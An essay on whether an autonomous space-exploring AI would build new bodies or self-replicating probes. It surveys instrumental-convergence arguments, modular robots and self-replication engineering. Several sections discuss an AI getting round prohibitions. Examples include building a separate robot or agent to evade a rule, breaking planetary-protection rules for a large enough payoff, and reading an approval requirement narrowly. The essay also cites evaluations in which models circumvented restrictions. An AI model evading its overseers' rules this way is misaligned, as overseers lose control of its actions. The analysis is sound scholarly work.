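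The new machine might also work against the AI that built it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable AI as humans do. In one example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the new system a copy of the original goal might not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete for the same resources. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognise this danger before they know how to prevent it, and therefore to prefer to delay improving themselves.

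The objection applies much more strongly to creating a new mind than to adding a new tool. When an AI attaches a drill to its spacecraft, its program and goal stay the same, and if the drill fails, the AI loses only some material and time. The objection applies again if the drill has its own intelligent controller. It is strongest for self-replicating probes, because each one would need enough intelligence to run a mine and a factory too far away for its creator to supervise it.

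Salib's argument is also weaker if, as *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If the paper is right, an AI could rationally accept an upgrade that changed its goals. It would still have a reason not to build a separate machine that would obstruct its current goals.

### Whether something else outweighs it

An AI could find that the benefits of a new body far outweigh the drawbacks and still refuse it, as Thorstad refuses to rob the bank. Bostrom lists several reasons why even an AI with no rivals might not develop a technology. For example, one of the AI's final values might forbid the technology, or the AI might have made a commitment that binds it even when breaking it would be convenient.

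Omohundro doubts that designers can rely on this kind of restraint. He imagines a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code, and predicts that it will treat the revulsion as another problem to solve. It could build a second agent to run the modified program, or add a new layer of software and make all its changes there. Similarly, an AI forbidden to alter its spacecraft could build a separate robot and work through that.

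These workarounds succeed only if the prohibition is too narrow. An AI that objects only to altering its spacecraft has no objection to building a robot. But if it wants people to decide what hardware it controls, secretly building a robot would also defeat that aim, so it has no reason to look for such a loophole. No one knows whether engineers can reliably train this broader preference into a very capable AI. Omohundro's examples of ways around a bad rule don't show that a better rule is impossible.

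Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If such an aversion can be arbitrarily strong, nobody can be certain that an agent will choose the option that gives it more power. However, an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it, so Tarsney suspects that the general tendency to seek power would remain. Designers usually know more than this observer because they chose the training, perhaps to produce such an aversion, and can test whether it worked.

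### Whether the AI plans in this way

Much of the argument treats an AI as an agent that gives each outcome a value and picks the action with the best average result. Omohundro expects sufficiently capable systems to become like this, because other patterns of preference waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ever being better off. A system able to examine itself would have a reason to remove such faults.

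Tarsney uses the same account of rationality in his proofs but doubts this argument for it. Gallow asks why an intelligent machine needs desires at all, given that most technology does useful work without any. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge a practical limit of their model, which is that its agent always finds the best strategy. A real agent would have to be more or less omniscient to do this. Their model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which they say makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to analyse. The model is therefore better suited to studying how an AI might mine an asteroid than how it might rebuild its own body.

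Even if an AI plans in this way, its goals come from its training. Thorstad argues that we can't learn much about which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. He gives the example that he can think of many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but thinking of more ways to harm her would not make him more likely to do it.

Training sometimes produces the wrong goal, and Thorstad discusses several cases. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether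 it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how an AI would behave over a long mission with real tools. A system can describe a rule correctly and still break it when the rule gets in the way of a task. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that AI models sometimes took steps nobody had requested, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task, though results varied by model and test. These findings are some evidence of how models choose means, but not that any of them would seek a different body.

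### Four missions

The argument gives different answers for different missions, even when the spacecraft is the same.

Take a mission with a short deadline. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for which developing advanced technology would be irrational because it would delay the milk. An explorer with little time is in a similar position. Suppose it needs b days to build a better instrument, cannot observe while building, and afterwards collects data m times as fast. On a mission of T days, building pays only if:

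m × (T − b) > T, or equivalently T > b × m ÷ (m − 1)

If the instrument takes 60 days to build and doubles the rate, the mission has to last more than 120 days for the AI to gain from building it. If the instrument increases the rate tenfold, about 67 days are enough. If the mission lasts 60 days or less, the instrument is not worth building, however much it would increase the rate. The formula does not apply when the existing body cannot answer the question at all. An AI that must find out whether the ocean is salty should build the drill if it will have any useful time left to drill.

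An explorer bound by planetary protection rules has to avoid contaminating places where life might exist. If it treats the rules as absolute, it will not send an unsterilised drill into the ocean, however much it would learn. If it instead subtracts, say, 5 points for a violation, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result applies, and it will break the rules for a discovery worth 8 points. With an open-ended goal, it may well come across such a discovery eventually.

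The AI would have its own reason to keep the ocean clean, at least at first, because microbes from Earth could make it impossible to tell whether the planet already had life. That reason would weaken once the AI knew, so the rule against contamination would still be needed. Planetary protection can also be a reason to change bodies, and the AI might build a sterile drill or a craft that collects spray from cracks in the ice without landing.

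An AI trained to seek approval before changing itself would have to wait twenty years for the agency's answer. If it really values approval, it will keep observing with its present body until the answer arrives. The agency could shorten the wait by approving a list of changes before launch, although the most useful change might be one that nobody had thought of.

The rule's wording also matters. An AI that needs approval only to alter "itself" might decide that a separate drilling robot doesn't count, so the rule should cover all the hardware it controls. Training could also have taught the wrong lesson, as it did with the keys and chests. If every request during training got an answer within minutes, the AI may have learned to wait for approval only when the wait is short. Its good behaviour near Earth, where answers also come quickly, would not reveal this.

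The argument is strongest for an AI with an unbounded goal and no rivals. Such an AI always has a use for more bodies, and nobody competes with it for the asteroids or stops it from using them. Tarsney finds that the general thesis predicts much more in this situation, because nearly absolute power is attractive to an agent with almost any goal, unless the drawbacks are very large or the agent already expects to do very well without it. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

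If this AI began in the Solar System, abundant resources elsewhere would not be enough to protect the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent with no concern for people could mine the Earth as well as the asteroids. It would leave the Earth alone only if taking its resources were not worth the effort. A harmless-sounding goal could therefore lead to the catastrophe in Thorstad's third claim, but only if the AI were powerful enough to overcome human resistance and had no values that would hold it back.

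Even an AI with no rivals might decide against self-replicating probes. The technology might require too many resources, or the AI might give too little weight to the distant future to consider the technology worth developing. Bostrom adds that an AI unsure of its own long-term stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Copies spread over many light years would be one example, because they could become rivals if their goals changed.

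## Choosing and rebuilding a robotic body

Suppose the AI's lander has come down on the ice and the AI wants to explore beyond the landing site. From orbit, it saw flat plains, steep ridges and cracks that may lead down to the water, but it can't tell which parts of the surface would support a heavy machine. It could send out one general-purpose robot, a group of specialised robots, or a robot that rearranges itself to suit the ground.

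### One robot, several, or one that changes

A general-purpose robot carries everything it might need wherever it goes. A robot with legs for climbing ridges also has to carry them across the plains, where wheels would use less energy. But the AI only has to learn to control one machine, and the frame can be thickest where the loads are greatest.

Joints are a weak point for any robot that is far from a repair shop. The Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, has 29 of them. If each joint had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that all 29 would last the year would be 0.99²⁹, or about 75 per cent. A stuck knee would matter more than a stuck finger, and the AI would have no second robot to use instead.

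Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* sums up the case for specialised robots: "No single robot fits every task". A wheeled rover does better indoors, for example, while a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. Each specialised robot can be simpler and better at its own job, but it needs its own battery, computer, radio and frame. Three robots with ten joints each are about as likely as one G1 to develop a fault, but the fault would usually affect only one of them. The chance of all three having a fault is under 0.1 per cent, though losing the only digger would still be a serious problem for the AI.

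A robot that rearranges itself could use the same parts first as a rover and then as a climber. This saves mass only if the AI doesn't need both at once, and every module needs its own motors and connectors, which add mass. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*, a review of robots that repair themselves, describes a similar problem in which extra components make a robot heavier and larger, so it needs more energy. This is most serious for a robot without a power cable.

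| Cost | One general-purpose robot | Several specialised robots | One self-rearranging robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Tools it isn't using | Duplicate batteries, computers and frames | Connectors and motors in every module |
| Strength | High if the frame is reinforced | Highest, but only for each robot's own job | Limited by the weakest connector |
| Power | Moves its whole mass on every trip | Moves only the robot that the job needs | Moves connectors and idle motors too |
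| Chance that no joint or motor fails in a year, at 1% each | 75% with 29 joints | 74% with three robots of ten joints | 13% with 100 modules of two motors |
| Control | One machine to learn | One controller for each robot | One for each shape and each change of shape |

On these figures, a robot with a hundred modules would almost certainly have failures, about two a year, so it is practical only if it can drop a broken module and attach a spare.

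### How modular robots change shape

A modular robot consists of many copies of a few simple units. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Columbia University that uses Truss Links, motorised bars that can lengthen and shorten. Each end of a bar holds a round magnet that turns freely. When two ends come close, the magnets swivel until they attract each other and snap together, so the bars don't have to line up precisely. To detach, a bar pulls its magnet back inside the casing, and a spring later pushes it out again.

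This kind of docking makes it hard to share power. Two earlier designs with roughly cubic modules, Molecubes and SMORES-EP, have connectors that carry power or data, but their modules fit together only at certain angles. Wyder and colleagues left out electrical contacts, so each bar runs on its own batteries. When a bar's charge gets too low, it contracts and drops off.

Software can plan a change of shape by treating the robot as a graph, with a line for each bar and a point for each place where bars meet. It then searches for a series of attachments and detachments that turns the current graph into the desired one. The robot might topple or pull itself apart partway through, so the software also has to check the forces at every step. The robot then needs a way to move in its new shape.

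Wyder and colleagues used graphs to recognise shapes but had not yet automated the planning. They intend to combine search with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find useful shapes, ways to move in each, and ways to change from one to another. To see what would happen without a plan, they sent random commands to simulated bars in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The bars formed a flat shape of six bars in 44.3 per cent of the runs but never folded into a three-dimensional one.

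Modular robots are weaker than fixed machines partly because of how loads add up. On Earth, holding one contracted Truss Link out horizontally takes a torque (turning force) of about 0.4 newton metres at the attached end. Two in a row take about 1.5 and three about 3.5. The torque grows with the square of the length, because each extra link adds weight and sits farther from the attached end. A crane's designer makes its arm thicker near the base, but a row of identical modules is the same thickness throughout. With a tenth of Earth's gravity, the same connector could hold up a row only about three times as long.

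The Columbia robots reached this limit when one had to lift part of another. The magnet on its lifting bar could not hold the weight of the whole structure, so the robot had to rest the bar on a ledge. Adding bars also increases a robot's mass faster than its connectors' grip, and joints where more than four connectors meet tend to fail.

*Toward Growing Robots*, a 2018 survey, lists earlier self-assembling robots with 2 to 30 modules, all of them proofs of concept. Several had an easier task because they worked on floating tables or in fluid, where the modules had little or no weight to lift.

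### Growing by absorbing parts

Wyder and colleagues use "robot metabolism" to mean that a robot grows by taking in parts from its surroundings or from other robots. The robot can receive only energy and modules like its own, and no outside machinery may physically help it.

A Truss Link weighs 280 grams and is 28 centimetres long when contracted and 43 centimetres when fully extended. Its materials cost over $200. In the main experiment, six of these bars started at the top of a 3.9-metre sloping course. Three formed a triangle and the other three a star, and the two shapes then joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

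The stick added only a sixth to the robot's mass but made it 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope, at about 18 centimetres a minute instead of 11. The gain came entirely from quicker steps, which took 16 seconds each instead of 36. Each step covered about a quarter less ground, though the distance varied widely. Wyder and colleagues excluded periods when a robot was stuck, so speeds over a whole journey might be lower.

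Growing sometimes made the robot slower. A triangle crawled at about a quarter of the speed of a single bar, but it could steer, while the bar could only move forwards and backwards. For a robot explorer, being able to go around a rock may well be worth the loss of speed.

The robots could also replace a part. When the walking stick ran out of power, the tetrahedron attached itself to a spare bar, dropped the dead one and used the spare in its place. In another experiment, a finished robot reached down through a slot and helped six other bars form a second tetrahedron. After the last change to the setup, this worked in three of ten attempts.

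People made the bars, placed the spares within reach, and built the slopes and the obstacle. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. The definition of robot metabolism allows this kind of control because it rules out physical help but not help with decisions.

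The experiments show that a body can grow from spare modules, but a person did the part of the work that an autonomous AI would have to do itself. The AI would also run out of bars unless it could make them from raw material, which is much harder than picking them up.

### Designing a body and its controller together

A body that moves well may be hard to control, so it can help to design the body and its controls together. *Optimization and control of actuator networks in variable geometry truss systems* (2025) describes a program that does this for trusses whose beams change length, mostly under air pressure. The program connects beams into networks, each controlled by a single signal. Driving every beam separately would allow more shapes but need more complicated controls.

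The program is a genetic algorithm, which creates many designs, scores them, and combines and alters the best to produce new ones. It searches for a truss that can perform several complex motions with a limited number of control signals. If 20 beams could each be long or short, separate controls would allow about a million combinations, but four networks would allow only 16. The program has to find an arrangement in which those few combinations include the useful ones.

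This would suit an explorer that wanted a simple, reliable robot and knew what the robot had to do. It is less suitable for unknown terrain, because the program optimises for motions chosen in advance. If the ice required a different motion, the AI would have to change the beams or their connections.

General-purpose AI models now have some of the skills for both parts of the job. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes two examples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a 3D model of a car transmission in design software. It also used a cheap robot arm to make a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five iterations. But these were separate demonstrations, and Astra did not design the arm. Modeling a transmission also doesn't show that the part would survive years of use.

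### How well AI controls bodies now

An AI that changes its body has to learn to use the new one. In one common method, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. An AI ten light years from Earth would have nobody to do this. But the amount of training needed is falling. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model that runs on the robot can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data.

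A test in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closer to the explorer's situation. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

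The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking. Every other model also reached its goal in every walking episode. In the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

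Handling household objects was much harder. In 90 episodes, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Digging through slush is probably more like handling laundry than moving beads on an abacus, so the overall score may overstate how well the models would control a robot explorer.

Results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

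Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests into an index. The best system's relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold over the previous year. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed specifically for robots. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

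How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. In tests before these latest models came out, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. An AI that rebuilt its body might be unable to keep using such a controller. *Robot-Use Agents* mentions another limit, the delay between commands caused by slow thinking and slow internet connections. An AI could avoid the connection delay by running on the robot's own computer, if that computer were powerful enough.

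Robots succeed much more often at a narrow job they have been specially trained to do. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's November announcement of a new robot model, includes a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96 per cent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands.

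Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved their performance, and that it fell only slightly on the real production line. 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google gave no figures for the number of trials or the speed of the work. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can learn a repetitive factory job, but much weaker evidence of how one would work on ground that nobody has seen before.

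### When a rebuild pays

Like a better instrument on a short mission, a new body has to repay the days spent building it. A rebuild can also fail, and the AI has to allow for that. Let T be the number of days left in the mission, and d the days the AI loses while it rebuilds and learns to use the new body. It gains information at rate r with its old body and r′ with the new one, and the rebuild has a chance p of working. If failure would end the mission, the AI can expect to learn more by rebuilding when:

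p × r′ × (T − d) > r × T

Suppose the rebuild takes 100 days, has a 90 per cent chance of working and would raise the exploration rate by half. With 1,000 days left, rebuilding gives an expected 0.9 × 1.5 × 900, or 1,215 days' worth of exploration at the old rate. Keeping the old body gives only 1,000, so the AI should rebuild. With 250 days left, rebuilding gives only 202.5, so the AI should keep its old body. The break-even point is about 386 days left. It would be 300 if the rebuild were certain to work, so the one-in-ten risk of losing everything raises it by about 86 days.

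If p × r′ is no greater than r, the AI should not risk the rebuild, however long the mission. If r′ is 50 per cent higher than r, for example, p has to be more than two-thirds for the rebuild to be worth the risk.

Today's robots could easily fall short of that. If a rebuild took 20 steps and each worked 96 per cent of the time, as in the Mercedes trial, the chance that all 20 would work would be only 44 per cent. Being able to detect and undo mistakes would help a lot. If the AI could notice a failed step and try it once more, the chance would rise to about 97 per cent, provided that failures were independent and did no damage.

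It also helps to keep the old body until the new one works. If a failed rebuild costs only the downtime, the AI goes back to its old rate, and the comparison becomes:

[p × r′ + (1 − p) × r] × (T − d) > r × T

Suppose a rebuild succeeds three times in ten, like the assisted folding at Columbia, and success brings a gain of 66.5 per cent. The rebuild would never be worth attempting if failure ended the mission. With the old body as a fallback, it is worthwhile if the time left is more than about six times the downtime. The AI therefore has good reason to build a separate robot from spare material before it considers cutting up the lander.

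Both formulas assume that the AI keeps learning at a steady rate in its old body. On unfamiliar ground, its learning will probably slow as it runs out of places that body can reach, which makes rebuilding worthwhile on a shorter mission. But the AI can't simply wait for this slowdown, because waiting leaves fewer days for a new body to make up for what the rebuild takes.

### Compact bodies and wide ones

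An AI that can alter its own structure also has to decide how large and complicated to make it. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, expects a single such entity to become compact and energy-efficient. If two come into conflict, he expects each to make its structure so complex that the other has to waste resources sensing, modelling and competing with it. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". It would drain both sides' resources, which gives them a reason to make peace.

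Omohundro adds that weaker entities might survive alongside stronger ones, because posing a hard problem appears to be easier than solving it. His argument depends on P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.

His claim about single entities is plausible for computers, cables and frames. Short cables waste less power than long ones, and a small frame is easier to move and support. But some of an explorer's instruments, such as telescopes and radio dishes, work better when they are large, so a compact design would not always be better, even after allowing for the extra fuel in Hein and Baxter's example.

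Compactness and efficiency can also conflict. Two small telescopes placed far apart can match the sharpness of one enormous mirror with much less material, so the less compact design is more efficient if the target is bright enough.

An AI might also spread out to cover a wide area. Several seismometers far apart can locate a tremor in the ice more accurately than one can. A single robot can't get the same result by visiting each place in turn, because the tremor will be over. Scattered instruments are also less likely to all be lost in one accident. But the AI has to power each of them separately and wait for signals to travel between them.

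Omohundro's claim therefore fits the parts of an exploring AI better than the whole. A lone explorer might well have small, efficient computers and robots, but spread them over a planet and add a very wide dish. It could also become complicated without a rival, because ridges, plains and a buried ocean need different equipment. Someone who found an intricate, sprawling machine on the ice could not conclude that it had been preparing for conflict.

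## Machines that build copies of themselves

An AI that places instruments all over a planet will soon use up the parts it brought. It will then need machines that make parts, and machines that make those machines. Von Neumann worked out the logic of machines that copy themselves long before engineers tried to design one in detail.

### Von Neumann's scheme

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists common arguments that self-copying machines are impossible. One is that such a machine would need a complete description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Another is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, since a factory can make cars but cars can't make a factory.

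Von Neumann avoided the endless series by using one description twice. His machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller runs the other two in the right order. Finally, a tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, but not the tape itself. The machine reproduces in four steps:

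1. The constructor reads the tape as instructions and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier treats the tape as plain data and makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine.
4. The controller switches the new machine on.

The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. Living cells do much the same when they use their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for the daughter cell.

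Hein and Baxter write the construction step as a formula:

instructions for B + machine A → machine B

If the instructions describe A, the result is a second A. But this second A has no instructions, so it can't build a third unless the copier makes a copy of the instructions for it.

In von Neumann's informal version, the machine moves about in a sea of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against the instructions on its tape, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. For a rigorous proof, he used an endless chequerboard in which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. Here the machine is a pattern of squares that extends an arm and turns blank squares into parts of a new machine. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) gives the size of the simplest example as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares for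 the instructions, so the instructions take up nearly five times as many squares as the box.

The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction. It doesn't show that anyone could build a self-copying factory, because a blank square on the chequerboard can simply become any part. The machine doesn't have to dig rock or melt metal, and nothing wears out. In the informal version, too, the machine doesn't have to make its parts, which come already finished. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme example of how much this matters. Reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

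How hard it is for a machine to copy itself therefore depends on what it starts with. *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the same NASA study, builds a four-phase development plan on this. In the first phase, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and gives it a copy of the program. The duplicate must then do the same, which the NASA team called the Fertility Test. In the second phase, the robot also assembles other useful products. In the third it gets only bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth only soil and ore. The Columbia robots, which had ready-made bars and a human operator, had not completed even the first phase.

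### The main designs

Three figures are enough to compare self-replicating systems. Seed mass is the mass of the first set of machines. Replication time is how long the system needs to build one working copy of itself. Closure is the share of its own parts that it can make from local material. Engineers call the remaining parts vitamins because the system has to get them from outside.

Freitas's probe is by far the largest of the main designs. He enlarged Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's plan for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship, until it could stop at its destination and carry a factory. At launch it would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, of which 10.1 million would be fuel. On arrival it would land a 443-tonne seed on a rocky moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would take another 500 years to build and fuel one new probe.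 The first copy would leave 1,000 years after landing, and the factory might build another every 500 years.

Freitas calculates that the seed would need 390,000 years to build the probe directly, so it first spends 500 years building a factory. A factory that builds more of itself keeps getting faster, in this case by about 1.3 per cent a year.

Freitas assumes complete closure, meaning that the factory makes everything on site, including its chips. He estimated its size from 1970s industrial plants, sometimes allowing for a tenfold improvement, and described the result as a demonstration of plausibility, not a set of blueprints. The factory has to process 3,860 kilograms of rock every second for 500 years, or about 108,000 tonnes for each tonne of finished spacecraft, not counting fuel. About two-thirds of that rock is needed for molybdenum, which the Daedalus engineers had specified for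 a spacecraft that people would build in a Solar System with plenty of industry. Freitas suggests that making the probe from more common elements might cut the mass or the replication time by a factor of ten or more.

NASA's study ran for ten weeks in the summer of 1980 and appeared in 1982. Its best-known design is a lunar factory that starts from a 100-tonne seed. The seed would spend a year unpacking and then produce its own mass in new machinery every year. If everything it made went into further growth, there would be 512 times as much machinery after ten working years.

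The team chose the one-year replication time as a trial figure and then estimated what equipment would achieve it. According to *Feasibility*, the seed would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes and need between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts of power. The team called these numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The factory is supposed to make its own electronics and furnace materials as well as its metal parts.

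Freitas and Gilbreath took the closure range often quoted for this factory, 90 to 96 per cent, from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. It is therefore not an estimate of how much of itself the lunar factory could make.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, proposed a much less ambitious probe, which would weigh under 100 kilograms and work among the asteroids of the Solar System. It would collect metal powder from an asteroid, mix it with a binder and print mechanical parts, which a robotic arm would then assemble. It could make about 47 kilograms of its 70-kilogram body, which Borgue and Hein round to 70 per cent. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors, radios and solar cells, would come from Earth.

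Borgue and Hein left these parts out because printers that can make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, more than the entire probe. The design therefore depends on a stock of spares, which they don't include in the probe's mass. To make five copies, the probe would have to carry another 115 kilograms of parts, well over its own weight. They also left some of the navigation to people on Earth, because they judged the AI of 2020 unable to run a large mining and manufacturing operation by itself.

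Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on some of the parts that Borgue and Hein would bring from home. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) reports 3D-printed electric motors. Diggers, printers and robotic arms all need motors, so a factory that can print them could make much of its own moving machinery. He has also identified a way to print circuits for neural networks from a similar range of materials. Neural networks are the kind of program behind most present-day AI.

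Ellery also argues that modern methods would simplify Freitas's factory, which has thirteen kinds of robot and equipment. For example, a 3D printer does some of both the making and the assembly of parts, and a factory that makes parts only when it needs them doesn't need warehouses. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) adds that the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base. He suggests building nuclear reactors there modelled on Magnox, an early British design that can run on natural uranium. This would avoid the need for enrichment equipment, which Borgue and Hein consider a drawback of making nuclear fuel in space.

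He calls self-replication a near-term capability. The motors are evidence for this, but he says only that their materials could come from space, and the printed circuits are a proposal. Neither shows that a factory could dig up rock and turn it into a working motor, let alone a computer, without help from Earth.

### The last few per cent

A closure of 96 per cent sounds almost complete. But a 100-tonne system with 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes of vitamins for every copy, so a stock of 20 tonnes allows five copies in all. The general formula is:

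number of copies = stock of vitamins ÷ (mass of system × (1 − closure))

The five copies include those made by other copies, because all the machines draw on the same stock. If every machine copied itself in each round, one would become two and then four, using 12 tonnes. The remaining 8 tonnes would be enough for only two of the four copies in the next round.

| Closure of a 100-tonne system | Vitamins for each copy | Copies from a 20-tonne stock |
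|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 2 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 200 |
| 100% | None | No limit from vitamins |

If a factory on the Moon cannot make some of its own parts, Earth can keep sending them, as Musk proposes to do with chips. At another star, an AI would have only the parts it brought, and any copy that left for a third star would have to take a share of them. With 96 per cent closure, the AI could build several more factories around its planet, but it could not start an endless series of probes.

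It is hard to close the gap because every new machine needs parts of its own. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds that the factory didn't already use. Those new kinds require others in turn, and the total comes to:

kinds of part needed = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

The factory needs 2,000 kinds of part if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list must end, because industry on Earth, with people to run it, already makes all the machines it uses, but they say nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

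Freitas and Gilbreath give chips, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples of vitamins, the parts that a self-copying system has to import. These parts are light and hard to make, so it is sensible to bring them from Earth. But because they are light, measuring closure by mass overstates how complete a system is. A system that can make 96 per cent of its own mass could need more kinds of machinery to make the remaining 4 per cent than it needs for all the rest.

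Chips are the hardest parts to make. By Freitas's estimates, a tonne of robots could make about 1.6 grams of ordinary parts a second but only about a milligram of chips. To make the factory's computers on time, the seed would have needed 709 tonnes of robots for fabricating electronics, more than its whole mass. In his design, half of a much smaller group of robots would instead spend 267 years only building more of themselves before switching to electronics. Robots that make and assemble parts still account for 165 tonnes of the 443-tonne seed, nearly all of it because of the electronics.

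This is a particular problem for an AI, because its program can't run in the next body without a computer. Ellery also thinks that a self-replicating probe would need a fairly capable AI to work at all, so a very basic computer wouldn't be enough.

Bearings are difficult to make because the balls have to be very hard, smooth and round, and the machine that grinds them needs good bearings itself. Sensors often need very pure materials, and the factory has to check their readings against a reference already known to be accurate.

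Marinko (2026) explains in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* why wire insulation belongs on the list, though it looks much simpler. Nearly all of it is plastic, made by a petrochemical industry that depends on carbon that living things concentrated over hundreds of millions of years. Glass fibre, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are brittle and heavy, and coating thin wires with them takes completely different equipment.

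### Ore, furnaces and plastics

Peter Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial engineering, complains that discussions of self-replicating probes concentrate on engines and AI and give only a single sentence to the hardest part, mining local material and building a copy. He accepts that physics doesn't forbid this but doubts anyone has worked out the industrial processes.

He considers digging up rock the easy part. The factory then has to separate the useful minerals from the rest, which on Earth usually relies on gravity or water. Heavy grains sink faster than light ones, for example, and some minerals stick to bubbles and float. Magnets and electric fields could do some of the separating on an asteroid, but nobody has used them there on an industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine dust that clings together.

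Choosing a different site would help. Ellery's preferred base, the Moon, has a sixth of the Earth's gravity, so small grains would still settle in a liquid but would take about six times as long as on Earth. On the moon in Freitas's design, they would take about 140 times as long. Some readers who replied to Marinko suggested spinning the equipment to replace gravity and starting with asteroids that already contain metallic iron and nickel.

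These answers work well for iron and nickel, which could provide frames, tools and many machine parts. They help much less with rare elements such as Freitas's molybdenum, which a factory would have to extract from enormous amounts of rock. NASA's lunar factory would separate minerals with an electric field, then dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid. It would have to recover nearly all the acid each time, or the acid would become another vitamin it had to import.

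Marinko next objects that a furnace needs a lining that can withstand great heat, and making the lining takes a furnace. He knows of no study that has worked through this problem step by step for a factory that starts with raw soil and can't throw away its gases and water.

The seed can bring its first furnace already lined, but the factory must make a new lining before the old one wears out, and another for every copy. NASA's design includes equipment for producing heat-resistant materials. Its paving robots melt soil in place with focused sunlight, which needs no furnace. Ellery suggests processing ores electrochemically in the solid state, which could reduce the amount of melting, although the factory would still need containers that survive the process. None of these proposals is the detailed process plan that Marinko asks for, with every material and waste product accounted for.

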